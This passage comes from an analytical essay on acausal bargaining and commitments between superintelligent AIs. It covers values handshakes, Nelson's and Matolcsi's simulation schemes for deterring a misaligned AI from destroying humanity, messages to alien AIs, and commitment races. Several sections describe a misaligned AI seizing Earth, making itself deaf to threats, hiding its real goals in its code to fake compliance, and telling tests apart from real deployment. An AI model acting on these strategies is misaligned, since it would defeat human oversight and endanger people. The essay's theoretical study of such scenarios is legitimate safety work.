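The odds may also be uneven. Eponymous, another reader, noted that an AI born early in the universe's history is probably older than those it meets, and so would want better terms. With square-root utility, an AI with probability p of winning everything will accept no less than p² of the total, and its rival will accept no less than (1 − p)².

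| Favorite's chance of winning | Least the favorite accepts | Least the other accepts | Left over to bargain about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

Some deal is always possible, but an AI with more than a 71% chance of winning would reject an even split. An AI that emerged very early might therefore refuse the equal treatment that 9-tsiak hopes for, even before it has met another AI.

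### The values handshake

Alexander returned to the handshake in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), in a passage quoted on LessWrong's reference page *Values handshakes*. He imagines that humans have built an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and that aliens in the Andromeda galaxy have built one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. Both AIs know that the human-built one has a 60% chance of winning a war between them. Instead of fighting, they rewrite themselves into a single successor that wants a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks.

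This differs from the deal in the story because the two AIs already know the odds. It avoids the losses of a war but doesn't insure either AI against being weak. Suppose one AI will turn out to be twice as old as the other, and neither knows which. A handshake in proportion to strength would give the older one 8/9 and the younger 1/9. With square-root utility, each AI values that prospect at 0.64 in advance and a guaranteed half at 0.71. An early agreement is still better, but much of its advantage over war disappears if the AIs can expect a proportional handshake anyway.

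Alexander argues that merging could be better than dividing the territory because the merged AI presents a united front to any third party and can put each resource to its best use. Suppose there are 100 units of matter that can each make three paperclips or one thumbtack, and 100 that can each make one paperclip or three thumbtacks. If the AIs split both kinds equally and don't trade, one makes 200 paperclips and the other makes 200 thumbtacks. A merged AI that weights the two goals equally makes 300 of each. Either AI could make at most 400 of its own product if it controlled all the matter, so an equal merger gives each 75% of its maximum.

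The gain can be larger when the goals overlap. Suppose both AIs could produce something that each values at 80% of its favorite product. If each uses its half for its own favorite, each gets 0.5. If both switch to the shared product, each gets 0.8. They need an agreement because an AI that switched alone would get only 0.4. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* uses a similar case, in which a million people each own a galaxy and can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values. All of them can gain by switching together, even if their values are linear. So overlapping goals can make a deal worthwhile even for the AIs that aphyer expected to gamble.

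The idea that compromise can give each side more of what it wants than its share of power alone would also appears in Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, and in Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation*. Compromise fails if the goals are exactly opposed. If one AI wants as much of something as possible and the other wants as little, averaging their goals equally gives no reason to prefer any amount. Alexander assumes that most value systems are not opposed like this. His reader KT thought that biological species compete so often for the same space and resources that some of their AIs would have irreconcilable goals. Competition for resources is weaker evidence than KT suggests, since two AIs that want the same matter for different purposes can still share it. Murphy described a harder case, an AI whose makers botched its goals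 so badly that it would welcome its own destruction if that also destroyed nearby galaxies. Neither a threat to destroy it nor an offer of safe territory would influence such an AI.

rahien.din raised a different worry, that an AI that keeps shaking hands will dilute its values until almost nothing is left. This need not happen if its partners bring territory of their own. An AI that merges with 99 others of equal size has only 1% of the weight in the merged AI, but over a hundred times the territory. Newcomers that bring almost nothing are more of a problem. If an old AI gives equal weight to each of ten of them in turn, its original goals end up with 1/1024 of the weight. It could avoid this by weighting newcomers by their strength, but then a newcomer like 9-tsiak gets very little protection.

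### What the mathematics of merging requires

The economist John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem explains why a merged AI would maximize a weighted sum. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, describe the version that matters here. Two parties want a single agent to act for both of them, and they agree on how likely each outcome is under every policy the agent could follow. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Every such policy maximizes

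w₁ × U₁ + w₂ × U₂

in expectation, where U₁ and U₂ are the two parties' utilities and w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights.

The reason is geometric. Each policy is a point on a graph with one party's expected utility on each axis. Because the agent can choose randomly between any two policies, the points fill a region with no dents. At any point on its outer edge, a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it, and the line's slope gives the weights.

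The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) notes that ignoring the second party is also Pareto-optimal. The weights have to come from bargaining, so they depend on what each side could expect without a deal.

Weights of 60 and 40 also don't necessarily produce a 60–40 mix. If all matter is equally suitable for paperclips and thumbtacks, an AI that maximizes 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks will make only paperclips. With square-root utilities, the same weights divide the matter 69–31, and the split is 60–40 only if the utilities are logarithmic. Critch suggests slightly adjusting the utility functions when the weights alone don't determine a single outcome. Two AIs negotiating a handshake would need to check what the successor would do with the weights they agreed on.

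Two AIs from different civilizations might also disagree about the facts, and Critch shows that fixed weights can then leave both worse off than necessary. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red, and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No robot with fixed weights can follow this policy. Whatever the color, it either splits the cake or gives all of it to the same person, except at borderline weights, where Alice or Bob still expects 20 or less.

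Critch's solution is to multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the agent has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red, their weights become 0.9 to 0.1, so Alice gets the cake.

Suppose two AIs merge with equal weights but disagree about how crowded the universe is. One thinks each new galaxy cluster has an 80% chance of being empty, and the other thinks 40%. If both treated the clusters as independent and the successor finds three empty ones in a row, the first AI's weight becomes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the second's. Both would have considered this a good bet when they merged. But an AI that still existed separately would have reason to back out after losing, so it matters that both actually become the successor.

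Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and know that this knowledge is mutual. He warns that real parties might lie about their beliefs or exaggerate how well they would do without a deal. 9-tsiak is much further from meeting this assumption, because it has to guess its rival's beliefs, goals and strength. The mathematics is therefore a better description of a deal that two AIs could reach after contact than of one that either could work out alone.

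### When the stronger side finds out

An older AI that finds a weak newcomer at its border no longer needs insurance. It would gain more by taking everything, even if it was once glad to promise half. In the story, an irreversible commitment prevents this.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) studies the same problem for human powers. In its example, the United States and China each have some chance of gaining a decisive advantage from advanced AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, and each side's utility is the logarithm of its resources. At even odds, the gamble is worth the same to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would far prefer a deal that gave them 5,000 each. Since each side would accept as little as 100, an agreement creates a surplus of 9,800 units to divide between them.

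The surplus falls to 6,016 units if one side has a 90% chance of winning, to 3,688 at 95%, and to 879 at 99%. Forethought proves that under these assumptions delay cannot increase the expected surplus. A rational forecaster's odds today are the average of the odds it expects to have tomorrow. If the odds are even now and will move to 90–10 one way or the other, the surplus drops to 6,016 either way. Because the surplus curve bends downward everywhere, waiting also shrinks the expected surplus when the odds start uneven. The leading side might still want to hold out for better terms, but the other side can give it enough of the surplus to make an early deal worthwhile.

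Agreeing to share helps less if the loser of a conflict would still keep something. Forethought also considers two parties with square-root utility, one of which will have 100 units and the other 25. Sharing equally raises each one's expected utility only from 7.5 to 7.91. If defense between galaxies is as strong as some writers think, a weak AI would keep most of what it holds, so an early agreement would be worth less than the story implies.

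Forethought's argument gives 9-tsiak a reason to agree before it learns its relative strength, but no reason to do so within milliseconds. Two rival countries might learn who is ahead within a few years, while two AIs in distant galaxies could go hundreds of millions of years without finding out. Forethought's main worry about early deals is that people will bind themselves before they are wise enough to choose well. 9-tsiak could address this by thinking for a million years before it agrees, and it could still know almost nothing about its rivals.

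Enforcement is the harder problem. Forethought suggests that two powers could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, build a joint enforcer, merge some of their functions, or install AI systems that would punish their own side for breaking the deal. The first three require contact. An AI that has met nobody can only bind itself, and a reader named MartMart doubted that it would. A being that may live forever will probably at some point benefit from breaking a promise, so an AI that kept the ability to break promises might do better. That advantage shrinks if other AIs can detect the ability and refuse to share with any AI that has it.

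### The policy of destroying every younger AI

The reader suntzuanime proposed the opposite commitment, to destroy every younger AI and every civilization that might build one. Suntzuanime argued, half in jest, that an AI that has not yet been destroyed must be the oldest. Another reader, Chevron, replied that an older AI might not have arrived yet. An AI expanding at nearly the speed of light would give little warning.

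The destructive policy can still be compared with sharing. Suppose again that the odds are even, utility is the square root of an AI's share, war causes no losses, and the stronger AI can tell what the weaker one would have done in its place. The table shows the expected utility of the AI whose policy is in the left column.

| Its policy | Against a destroyer | Against an AI that shares with everyone | Against an AI that shares only with sharers |
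|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy weaker AIs | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Share with everyone | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Share only with sharers | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Destroyers do well against AIs that share with everyone, because they take everything when they win and get half when they lose. They gain nothing extra against AIs that share only with sharers, which is why the condition in 9-tsiak's first commitment matters. An AI that makes this conditional commitment does no worse against destroyers than another destroyer would, and it gets 0.71 instead of 0.50 when it meets an AI with the same commitment.

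The bargain depends on how likely the older AI thinks it is to meet a stronger one. Naclador argued that a very old AI, reasonably sure of never meeting one, would have little reason to restrain itself. If such an AI exists, the commitments of younger AIs won't protect them from it.

### Can an AI that never existed have leverage?

9-tsiak at first refuses to spare biological civilizations, arguing that "nonexistent beings hold no leverage." If it destroys a civilization, the AI that the civilization would have built can never retaliate. If that AI does exist, its makers survived, and it gains nothing by punishing anyone for what might have happened to them. Older Brother answers that it will carry out the threat anyway, and 9-tsiak gives in.

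The reader Loquat thought it should not have, because an AI that is considering the question already exists, and nothing it decides can undo that. Loquat thought such an AI should make peace with existing AIs and conquer civilizations that have not yet built one, as established companies might collude to keep out competitors.

Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, generalizes the objection. An agent that expects counterfactual mugging can benefit by committing itself before the coin lands, but it can't commit itself before it exists. Once it exists, it gives something up in a deal with agents that never came to exist and gets nothing in return.

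Armstrong allows two exceptions. The first is when an agent is unsure whether it is real or a simulation that someone is using to decide whether to create it, since agreeing might help bring about the real one. The second is when a large network of existing agents might enforce the deal. Older Brother's threat fits the second exception, because its leverage would come from any existing AIs that made the same threat and could punish 9-tsiak for destroying a civilization, even though Older Brother never existed.

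But it is unclear why they would take on the risks of enforcement. Loquat pointed out that an AI that had been conquering young civilizations might have grown larger than its punisher, and could win a war between them. The punisher would risk its own destruction to benefit AIs that don't exist yet and will compete with it if they ever do. So AIs would have reason to spare young civilizations only if a strong network of enforcers were already established, or if they cared about those civilizations for other reasons.

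The case for hiding is weaker still. Seth observed that if alien signals changed a civilization's values, the AI it later built would share those values and owe its existence to the signals. Hiding protects the AI that the civilization would build if left undisturbed, but prevents the one it would have built after receiving the signals. If possible AIs have a claim to be allowed to exist, both of these AIs have it, and 9-tsiak can't satisfy both claims.

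## Threats issued before an AI exists

In Alexander's story, one AI threatens another before the two have met. Humans could try the same thing with AIs not yet built. Rolf Nelson proposed that humans promise that, if they ever have a well-behaved superintelligence, they will use it to simulate hostile AIs and reward those that spare humanity. A hostile AI might respond by making itself unable to understand such promises. A later proposal is for humanity to tell alien civilizations that its AI will fight any misaligned AI it meets, in the hope that a misaligned AI will make itself partly aligned before they meet.

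### Nelson's promise

Nelson made his proposal in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity. He imagined two possible outcomes for 2040. Humans might build an aligned AI, with the goals they intended. Or they might accidentally build an AI whose only goal is to compute some number to 400 decimal places, and which is about to turn the whole Earth into computers to do so. Nelson asked what someone in 2007 could do to deter the second AI, assuming that nothing could make the first outcome more likely.

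Nelson responded by making a public promise. If the aligned AI arrives, he will ask it in about 2050 to recreate the AI that might have destroyed everyone, with the same beliefs, goals and observations. The copy will run until it is about to decide what to do with humanity. If it attacks, he will switch it off before it finishes its calculation. If it rewrites itself to be friendly and finds a harmless way to do the calculation, he will let it finish. A real misaligned AI in 2040 will have read the whole internet, including the promise. It can't tell whether it is the original or the copy, so it may decide not to attack.

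Nelson later found a precedent in a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga. In it, the villain Dr. Evil learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that a rational Dr. Evil should surrender.

Even an AI that follows causal decision theory can have a reason to comply, because if it is the copy, sparing the simulated humans causes Nelson to let it finish. The humans need a less common kind of reasoning. By 2050 they are safe, and running the simulation can only help people in the history where the misaligned AI won. The survivors are like the agent in counterfactual mugging who is asked to hand over $100 after the coin lands heads. An updateless civilization would run the simulation anyway, but any other would have to be held to its promise by habit, honor or law. Nelson's *Things that could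 go wrong (version 2)* (2012) lists this "credibility gap" among the ways the plan could fail.

Nelson also doubted that anyone in 2007 could work out the best promise to make. He therefore suggested an "Open Promise", under which humans would ask an AI after the Singularity which promise they should have made, and then keep it as if they had made it. Keeping it could use no more than about a hundred-thousandth of their resources, and the commitment would have to raise humanity's prospects by at least the same proportion, for example by cutting the risk of extinction from 50% to below 49.9995%. A promise this vague is easy to escape, and Nelson himself worried that the survivors would keep it in some trivial and convenient way.

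### How many simulations would be enough?

Suppose the AI thinks humans had a 1% chance of building an aligned AI, and that they would then run N simulations of an AI in its position. If it counts every such AI, real or simulated, in proportion to the chance that it exists, its own chance of being simulated is

0.01N / (0.01N + 0.99).

One simulation gives 1%, five give about 5%, and a thousand give 91%.

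This way of counting follows the self-indication assumption. On a simple version of the self-sampling assumption, the chance that the AI is simulated stays at 1% however many copies humans run, because it is simulated only if humans succeeded. The two assumptions agree if the universe holds many civilizations and some of them succeeded, because the simulated AIs and the real ones then all exist.

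The humans could pick at random which hostile AIs to simulate. This answers some readers' objection that nobody could simulate them all, since one might want digits of pi and another large prime numbers. If there are a million equally likely kinds instead of one, a particular kind is a million times less likely to be the real AI and a million times less likely to be the subject of any given simulation. The two reductions cancel, so an AI of that kind has the same odds of being in a simulation as it would if it were the only kind.

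### Making oneself unable to understand the threat

A 2010 reply on LessWrong proposed that the AI, before it looks at the outside world, rewrite itself so that it cannot understand threats of this kind. Anyone who later simulates the AI will find that the copy does the same before any threat can reach it. Nelson's promise is decades older than the AI, but the AI's commitment comes first inside the simulation. The commitment is therefore logically first, and there is no point in threatening the AI.

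The humans could still carry out the threat, whether or not the AI can understand it. Another LessWrong reader worked out what deafness would then cost, using three probabilities:

- Pb, the AI's chance of achieving its goal if it seizes Earth;
- Pg, its chance of achieving the goal if it spares Earth;
- Pn, the chance that it is not in a simulation.

A deaf AI seizes Earth. If it is real, it succeeds with probability Pb. If it is a copy, the humans switch it off and it fails. Its overall chance is therefore Pb × Pn. An AI that spares Earth succeeds with probability Pg in either case. Deafness pays only if

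Pb × Pn > Pg.

If seizing Earth gives the AI a 99% chance of success and sparing it gives 95%, deafness is the better choice only if Pn is above 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. A 5% chance of being in a simulation therefore makes deafness a mistake. With a 1% chance that humans built an aligned AI, five simulations would be enough, if the AI counts copies in the first way described above. An AI with much more to gain from Earth is harder to deter. If sparing Earth would cut its chance of success to 50%, deafness is the better choice unless the AI thinks it is about as likely to be simulated as not.

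These figures are for the case in which the humans switch off every deaf copy. If they instead let a deaf copy finish its calculation with probability r, deafness is worth Pb × (Pn + (1 − Pn) × r). For an AI that thinks it has an even chance of being real, deafness is then the better choice at 99% and 95% only if the humans let more than about 92% of deaf copies finish.

The two sides are playing Chicken. If neither yields, the humans lose nothing, because switching off a copy even saves electricity. They also gain nothing if the AI yields, because they have already survived. An AI that expects them to be indifferent might reasonably expect them not to run simulations at all, in which case it is real and can do as it likes. Whether ignoring the threat is a good idea therefore depends mostly on how reliably people keep promises that no longer benefit them.

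The 2010 reply also works only if an AI can rewrite itself before it knows anything about the world. Nelson's AI has already absorbed the internet. Systems that learn from human writing, as current ones do, will likewise have read about simulation threats long before they can edit their own code. An AI that did manage to shut out threats at the very start would have to guess what else it might miss. Unless it could tell threats from offers in advance, it would shut out the offers too.

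An AI might also ignore such threats without having chosen to. Nelson suggests that its makers, confident that they live in the real world, might program that belief into it as an axiom, or that it might have evolved to ignore the possibility of simulation because doing so was useful. He considers such an AI irrational, in the sense that AIs in its position would do better on average if they took the possibility seriously. He also mentions an AI that treats this sort of deterrence as coercion and has a policy of ignoring it or retaliating. That AI may not be irrational, because others have less reason to threaten it if they know it never gives in.

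### From a threat to an offer

A superintelligence would lose very little by leaving Earth alone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. If it left a hole for Earth's sunlight, it would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the energy it could collect. This is like asking a man with $170 billion for $77. Yudkowsky's point is that such men don't give away $77 just because they can afford to, and the AI would likewise need some other reason to let the sunlight through.

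David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) tries to supply one. Matolcsi proposes that if humans build an aligned superintelligence and settle a large part of the universe, they should simulate many societies that are about to build AI. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators watch what it does. It passes if it prevents anyone from building other dangerous AIs, otherwise leaves people alone, and changes its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before it has changed its code, it gets at most a computer to run on.

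This repairs a weakness in Nelson's version, which works best on an AI with a finite task. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible may not care about paperclips inside a simulation, but it can make real ones out of real planets. Suppose it values planets equally and thinks it has a chance s of being simulated. Sparing Earth gains it ten planets if it is simulated and costs it one if it is not, so it should spare Earth if

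10s > 1 − s,

which means if s is above one in eleven, or about 9%.

Matolcsi says he is not threatening anyone. By most goals an AI might have, it is better off because the simulators exist, even if some of its copies turn down the offer, so an AI that ignores threats would have no reason to ignore him. Nelson called his promise deterrence, but it can be read the same way, because the copy he switches off would never have run without him. Instead of ignoring every threat and offer, a misaligned AI would do better to refuse only those that would leave it worse off than if the other party had never existed, and to consider the rest.

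### What the offer would cost

Matolcsi wrote partly in answer to Nate Soares, co-author of the paper on functional decision theory, who doubts that surviving humans could afford this. The cost is easy to estimate if the AI values resources linearly and counts real and simulated copies in proportion to their chance of existing. Let a be the chance that humans built an aligned AI, and c what it costs a real misaligned AI to spare them. The total reward across all simulations must then be more than

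c × (1 − a) / a.

Running more simulations raises the AI's chance of being in one, but the reward in each can then be smaller, so the total stays the same. On the self-sampling view, only the size of the individual reward matters, so a few simulations with large rewards would be better than many with small ones.

An AI that spares Earth may give up more than one planet, because it could expand sooner if it turned Earth into a factory. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would reduce the resources within its reach by at most one hundred-millionth, even if aliens are expanding in our direction. The table shows the minimum total reward in both cases.

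| Chance that humans built an aligned AI | Reward if sparing Earth costs one planet | Reward if it costs a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 planets | One millionth of everything within reach |
| One in a million | A million planets | 1% of everything within reach |
| One in a billion | A billion planets | Ten times everything within reach |

If the chance is 1%, the survivors could easily provide the reward. Soares's strongest objection is that the true figure may be far lower than people's uncertainty suggests. Someone can give humanity a 20% chance of success and still believe that the outcome is almost settled, without knowing which way. Soares illustrates this by supposing that we are 75 lucky coin flips away from success. The histories in which we succeed would then have a share of one in 2⁷⁵, and the reward for a single planet would be about 4 × 10²² planets, probably more than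 there are within reach.

Matolcsi doesn't think the odds are so bad, and he also thinks Soares is counting from the wrong date. The simulators could come from a history that split off 200 years ago instead of today, or from any civilization similar enough to ours for someone in it to have thought of the same plan. This seems right, but if alignment is too hard for every civilization that resembles ours, counting more of them wouldn't improve the odds.

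Soares also doubts that the survivors would want to give up planets. They could use them for good lives of their own, and he suspects that one large flourishing universe is worth more than two small ones. Matolcsi concedes that the deal is bad for a strict utilitarian, since it gives up several planets to save one. He supports it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. He argues that only a few people would need to feel the same way, and he has promised to put many of his own resources into the deal.

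### Why the AI might still refuse

The AI has to commit itself before it is clever enough to tell whether the world around it is real, because once it knows that it is real, it has nothing left to gain by agreeing. Two rivals have the same reason to agree before they know which of them is stronger. An offer that lapses if the recipient examines it too closely still sounds like a swindle, as critics of similar schemes have said. The AI needs to be sure that nobody chose the terms to exploit its ignorance.

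A clever AI might also learn to recognize tests without meaning to. Several car manufacturers sold engines that ran cleanly only when their software detected an emissions test. A reader of Nelson's proposal suggested that software which learned to do well both in tests and on the road could have ended up behaving the same way. Matolcsi thinks the simulators could prevent this by interfering with the AI's sensors and even its thoughts, or by letting biological life evolve on a real planet under a false sky. In *Message to Any Future AI*, addressed to AIs that may one day read it, Alexey Turchin adds that a simulation may be inside another, with no way to know how many levels there are. An AI that believes it has escaped one test could therefore still be in another.

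The AI could also give itself reason to suspect that it is in a simulation. It might conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times, and reward every copy for going ahead with the conquest. If it expects to do this, it has reason to think it is already in one of those simulations, where killing humans brings a reward. Nelson raised this possibility in 2007 for an AI that follows something like evidential decision theory, and Matolcsi says he doesn't know how to reason about it. He still thinks sparing humans would be a worthwhile precaution, because the AI would give up little by doing so. He may be right, but the same argument applies to every other simulator the AI can imagine, including any that reward it for something humans would hate. He replies that few others would have as good a reason as Earth's own descendants to simulate Earth just before superintelligence.

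Even if the AI accepts the offer, many people could die first. Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to the number killed during the takeover, but losing a few planets would matter little to an AI that might lose the whole universe to a rival if it hesitates. The simulations might also contain people who suffer. Matolcsi would prefer to fill them with unconscious imitations or willing actors, and if that isn't possible, would give the inhabitants a good afterlife. Nelson says ethical rules against creating such minds are one thing that might stop a future civilization from keeping his promise.

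### A message to misaligned AIs elsewhere

Nelson and Matolcsi both address an AI that humans might build. *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens*, a LessWrong post from about 2022, is mainly about AIs that aliens might build. Its author proposes that humanity send other civilizations everything it knows about aligning AI, together with a commitment about what humanity's own aligned AI will do when it meets another:

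1. It will fight any AI that is not aligned with its makers' values.
2. It will also fight an aligned AI whose makers knew of this commitment and did not adopt it themselves.
3. It will share the universe with an aligned AI whose makers did adopt it, once it has confirmed this by reading the AI's source code.

The author hopes that a misaligned AI that expects to meet hostile AIs will give some weight to its makers' values while it still can. Humans would benefit directly if our own AI turned out to be misaligned, because it might spare us to appease those AIs. The second rule is meant to stop civilizations from enjoying this protection without contributing to it.

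Under the commitment, we ask alien AIs to serve their own makers rather than us, for two reasons. The AIs cannot learn our values from so far away, and their makers would be less likely to join if we demanded that the AIs obey us.

Suppose a misaligned AI thinks it has an even chance of meeting an AI that will carry out the threat, and an even chance of losing the war if it does. It then has a 25% chance of losing everything. If it values resources linearly and the winner of a war loses nothing, it can expect to keep 75% of what it would have in peace. It would be willing to devote as much as 25% of its resources to its makers' values if that removed the danger completely. If its utility were instead the square root of its resources, it would devote as much as 44%. If a 10% chance of losing everything remained after the concession, the linear AI would devote at most about 17%, because 0.83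 × 0.90 is about 0.75.

The concession also depends on how much the AI cares about the distant future. An AI that discounts the future by only a hundred-millionth per year gives a loss 500 million years away less than 1% of the weight of a loss today. If its resources came in a steady stream, a 25% chance of losing everything at that point would justify giving up less than 0.2% now. Even that share would be far more than its makers need to survive.

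### Obeying, pretending or refusing

An AI that gives in to one threat may attract others. If it concedes 25% to the first civilization that threatens it and 25% of the remainder to a second, it is left with 56%. If refusing the first had discouraged the second, it would have kept 75% on average. Unlike in Matolcsi's scheme, the AI here is worse off because the other side exists. An AI that ignores threats but considers offers would consider Matolcsi's offer and ignore the message from Earth. A third possibility is for the AI to adopt a surrogate goal, so that anyone threatening it would target something less important.

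The second rule punishes only civilizations that knew of the commitment, so a civilization that expected such messages could also protect itself by not listening for them.

An AI in a simulation would find it difficult to fake compliance, because the simulators own the hardware, can read every change it makes to itself, and have superintelligent help in checking it. An AI preparing for contact has far better opportunities to cheat. It might have hundreds of millions of years to hide its real goals in its code. If its makers died long ago, it could invent makers whose values matched its own, and nobody would be left to say what the real ones valued. It could also put off any real change until another AI came near, too late to help the people the threat was supposed to protect. A rule that rewarded an AI for how it had treated its makers would give it a reason to act early, but the record of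 that treatment would have to be hard to forge.

The threat must also be believable, and war uses far more resources than switching off a simulation. Suppose our AI meets a misaligned AI of equal strength that has refused to change, and a war would destroy a third of all resources. If our AI accepts an even division, it gets half. If it carries out the threat, it can expect only half of what remains, or a third of the original total, so it loses a sixth of the total to punish something that has already happened. The author accepts this loss, arguing that the waste is what makes the threat frightening.

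The threat is a good policy only if most misaligned AIs give in. Suppose a compliant AI devotes a quarter of its half to its makers' values, and we value this at 40% as much as our own use of the same resources. Each compliant AI is then worth 5% of the total to us, while we lose a sixth of the total with each refusal, so the threat breaks even only if about 77% comply. If alien AIs can foresee this calculation and doubt that enough of them will give in, they have reason to doubt that our AI will ever commit to the threat.

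Matolcsi also considers threatening to punish an AI by creating huge amounts of whatever it most dislikes, but rejects such threats on principle and adds that a clever AI might not yield to them anyway.

### Could anyone send the message?

The writer admits having thought much harder about whether to send the message than about how. Our radio signals are expected to become illegible within a few hundred light-years, while the civilizations meant to receive the message may be hundreds of millions of light-years away. The post suggests using a particle collider as an antenna, putting a giant mirror in orbit to make the Sun appear to blink, or seeding space with bacteria that carry the text in their DNA. The text would have to explain minds, values and commitments to readers who share no language with us. The writer concedes that all this may require an aligned superintelligence, which humans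 might fail to build.

If the message got through, it would arrive only a little ahead of our AI, which would greatly strengthen the threat. Suppose the aliens built their AI on the day they received the message, and ours began expanding on the day we sent it. If both AIs expanded at half lightspeed, ours would be three times as old as theirs when they met, and under the cube law it would win 27 wars out of 28. At 0.9 times lightspeed, it would be 19 times as old.

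As a fallback, the author argues that the commitment may be useful even if nobody sends anything. If humans decide to make it, that is some evidence that other civilizations will have the same idea, and our own AI could take this into account. The mechanism between civilizations would then be purely acausal and much weaker, because our AI would learn only that one species, which may or may not be typical, once found the argument appealing.

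In 2025, another writer proposed a more modest broadcast, a warning that Earth may soon produce a dangerous AI. A misaligned AI could spread faster by radio than by ship, by sending programs or blueprints that recreate it wherever someone runs or builds them. The warning would advise aliens never to run or build anything described in a signal from Earth until they had somehow verified that no malicious AI controlled the planet. Since all radio signals travel at the same speed, a warning sent ten years before the takeover would stay ten years ahead of the first malicious program.

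The proposal is supposed to protect humans in two ways. If aliens are on their guard, an AI that takes over Earth would expand more slowly and gain less from the takeover, so it may be less willing to risk one. The broadcast would also ask aliens to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well, and promise that we would do the same for their AIs. The writer suggests aiming at clusters of Sun-like stars in the Andromeda galaxy, because any aliens nearby probably know about us already. An AI would have to wait about five million years for a reply from there, or for evidence that nobody would reply.

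Critics replied that we don't know where to aim and that the broadcast would take enormous energy. A signal barely legible at 300 light-years would be about 70 million times weaker at Andromeda, so the receiver would have to be about 8,300 times as wide. The writer hopes for aliens with receivers the size of a planetary orbit, which would be more than large enough if they happened to point one at Earth. One critic argued that the broadcast would change nothing, since older civilizations with probes near Earth could inform the younger ones themselves. That critic also considered the idea whimsical science fiction, and no reason to divert money that could save lives today.

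A defender of the broadcast compared it to a victim shouting out of an open window that a man named Jack is about to commit murder. Neither the victim nor Jack knows whether the police are outside. On this view, the intended audience is our own AI, which will still be unsure about aliens when it decides what to do with us. But a superintelligence could look up the power of our transmitters and estimate the chance that anyone heard. The broadcast influences it only to the extent that aliens might really have heard, or that it believes aliens already favor AIs that are kind to their makers.

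Even a tiny chance might be enough, because sparing humans would take so little of what the AI could reach. If the AI values resources linearly and would give up a hundred-millionth of them by complying, it should comply when that raises its chance of keeping everything by more than one in a hundred million. But at such small probabilities, the AI has to consider every other kind of alien too. Some might distrust any AI that had bargained with its makers, and our broadcast gives no evidence about which kind is more common.

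## Two AIs that commit before they learn about each other

In most of the schemes described so far, one side makes a threat or an offer and the other decides how to respond. But both sides may be able to commit, and each may want to do so before learning what the other has done. Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem*. He worries that two AIs could bind themselves early to incompatible demands and discover many years later that neither can back down.

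### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents he calls consequentialists, a word he uses more narrowly than most philosophers do. A consequentialist in his sense chooses actions entirely by their expected consequences and doesn't care how the present situation came about. If a robber threatens it, it compares what will happen if it pays with what will happen if it refuses, and it doesn't consider that the robber created the danger on purpose.

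Kokotajlo describes consequentialist agents as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Concern for their reputation usually restrains them. For example, a consequentialist child will refuse to hand over his lunch money if he thinks paying would invite more bullying. But reputation matters less if a single encounter decides the fate of millions of galaxies.

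Parfit described a similar contest in *Reasons and Persons*. Two people share a desert island. Neither can deceive the other, and neither ever does what he believes will be worse for him. One of them has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he turns himself into a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats. He can now force the other to work as his slave. The slave can escape this by visibly becoming someone who always ignores threats. This works because the master had not already threatened to disregard any such change. If he had, the slave would have had no safe way to free himself. But the master forgets that the slave has changed and demands a coconut. The slave refuses, and the master blows them both up.

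### Why each side hurries

In the game of Chicken described earlier, a driver should throw out the steering wheel without looking only if the chance that the other driver has already done so is below 10%. This assumes that an uncommitted rival stays uncommitted while the first driver looks. If the rival is instead sure to use the delay to commit, a driver who looks first always has to swerve and lose 1, so committing blindly is better as long as the chance of a crash is below 2 in 11, or about 18%. When a crash loses 1,000 instead of 10, the same change in assumption raises the threshold from 0.1% to about 0.2%.

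The fear of losing the race therefore roughly doubles the risk that a driver should accept. When a crash would be catastrophic, this risk is still very small, and well-informed AIs would rarely take it. The danger comes from badly informed AIs. If two AIs are each 99.95% sure that the other will hold back, both will commit and destroy each other.

One objection is that no superintelligence would be this stupid, since even humans can see the disaster coming. Kokotajlo replies that an AI has reasons to think longer and reasons to commit sooner, and that the reasons to commit sooner will make it commit earlier than is wise. When it commits, it may understand less about bargaining than we do. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns to either end the game and take the larger part of a pot or let the pot grow. Both do better if they let it grow for a long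 time, but each wants to take the money just before the other does.

In effect, an AI that becomes updateless makes many commitments at once. Kokotajlo thinks consequentialists have strong incentives to do this as soon as they can.

### The advantage of knowing less

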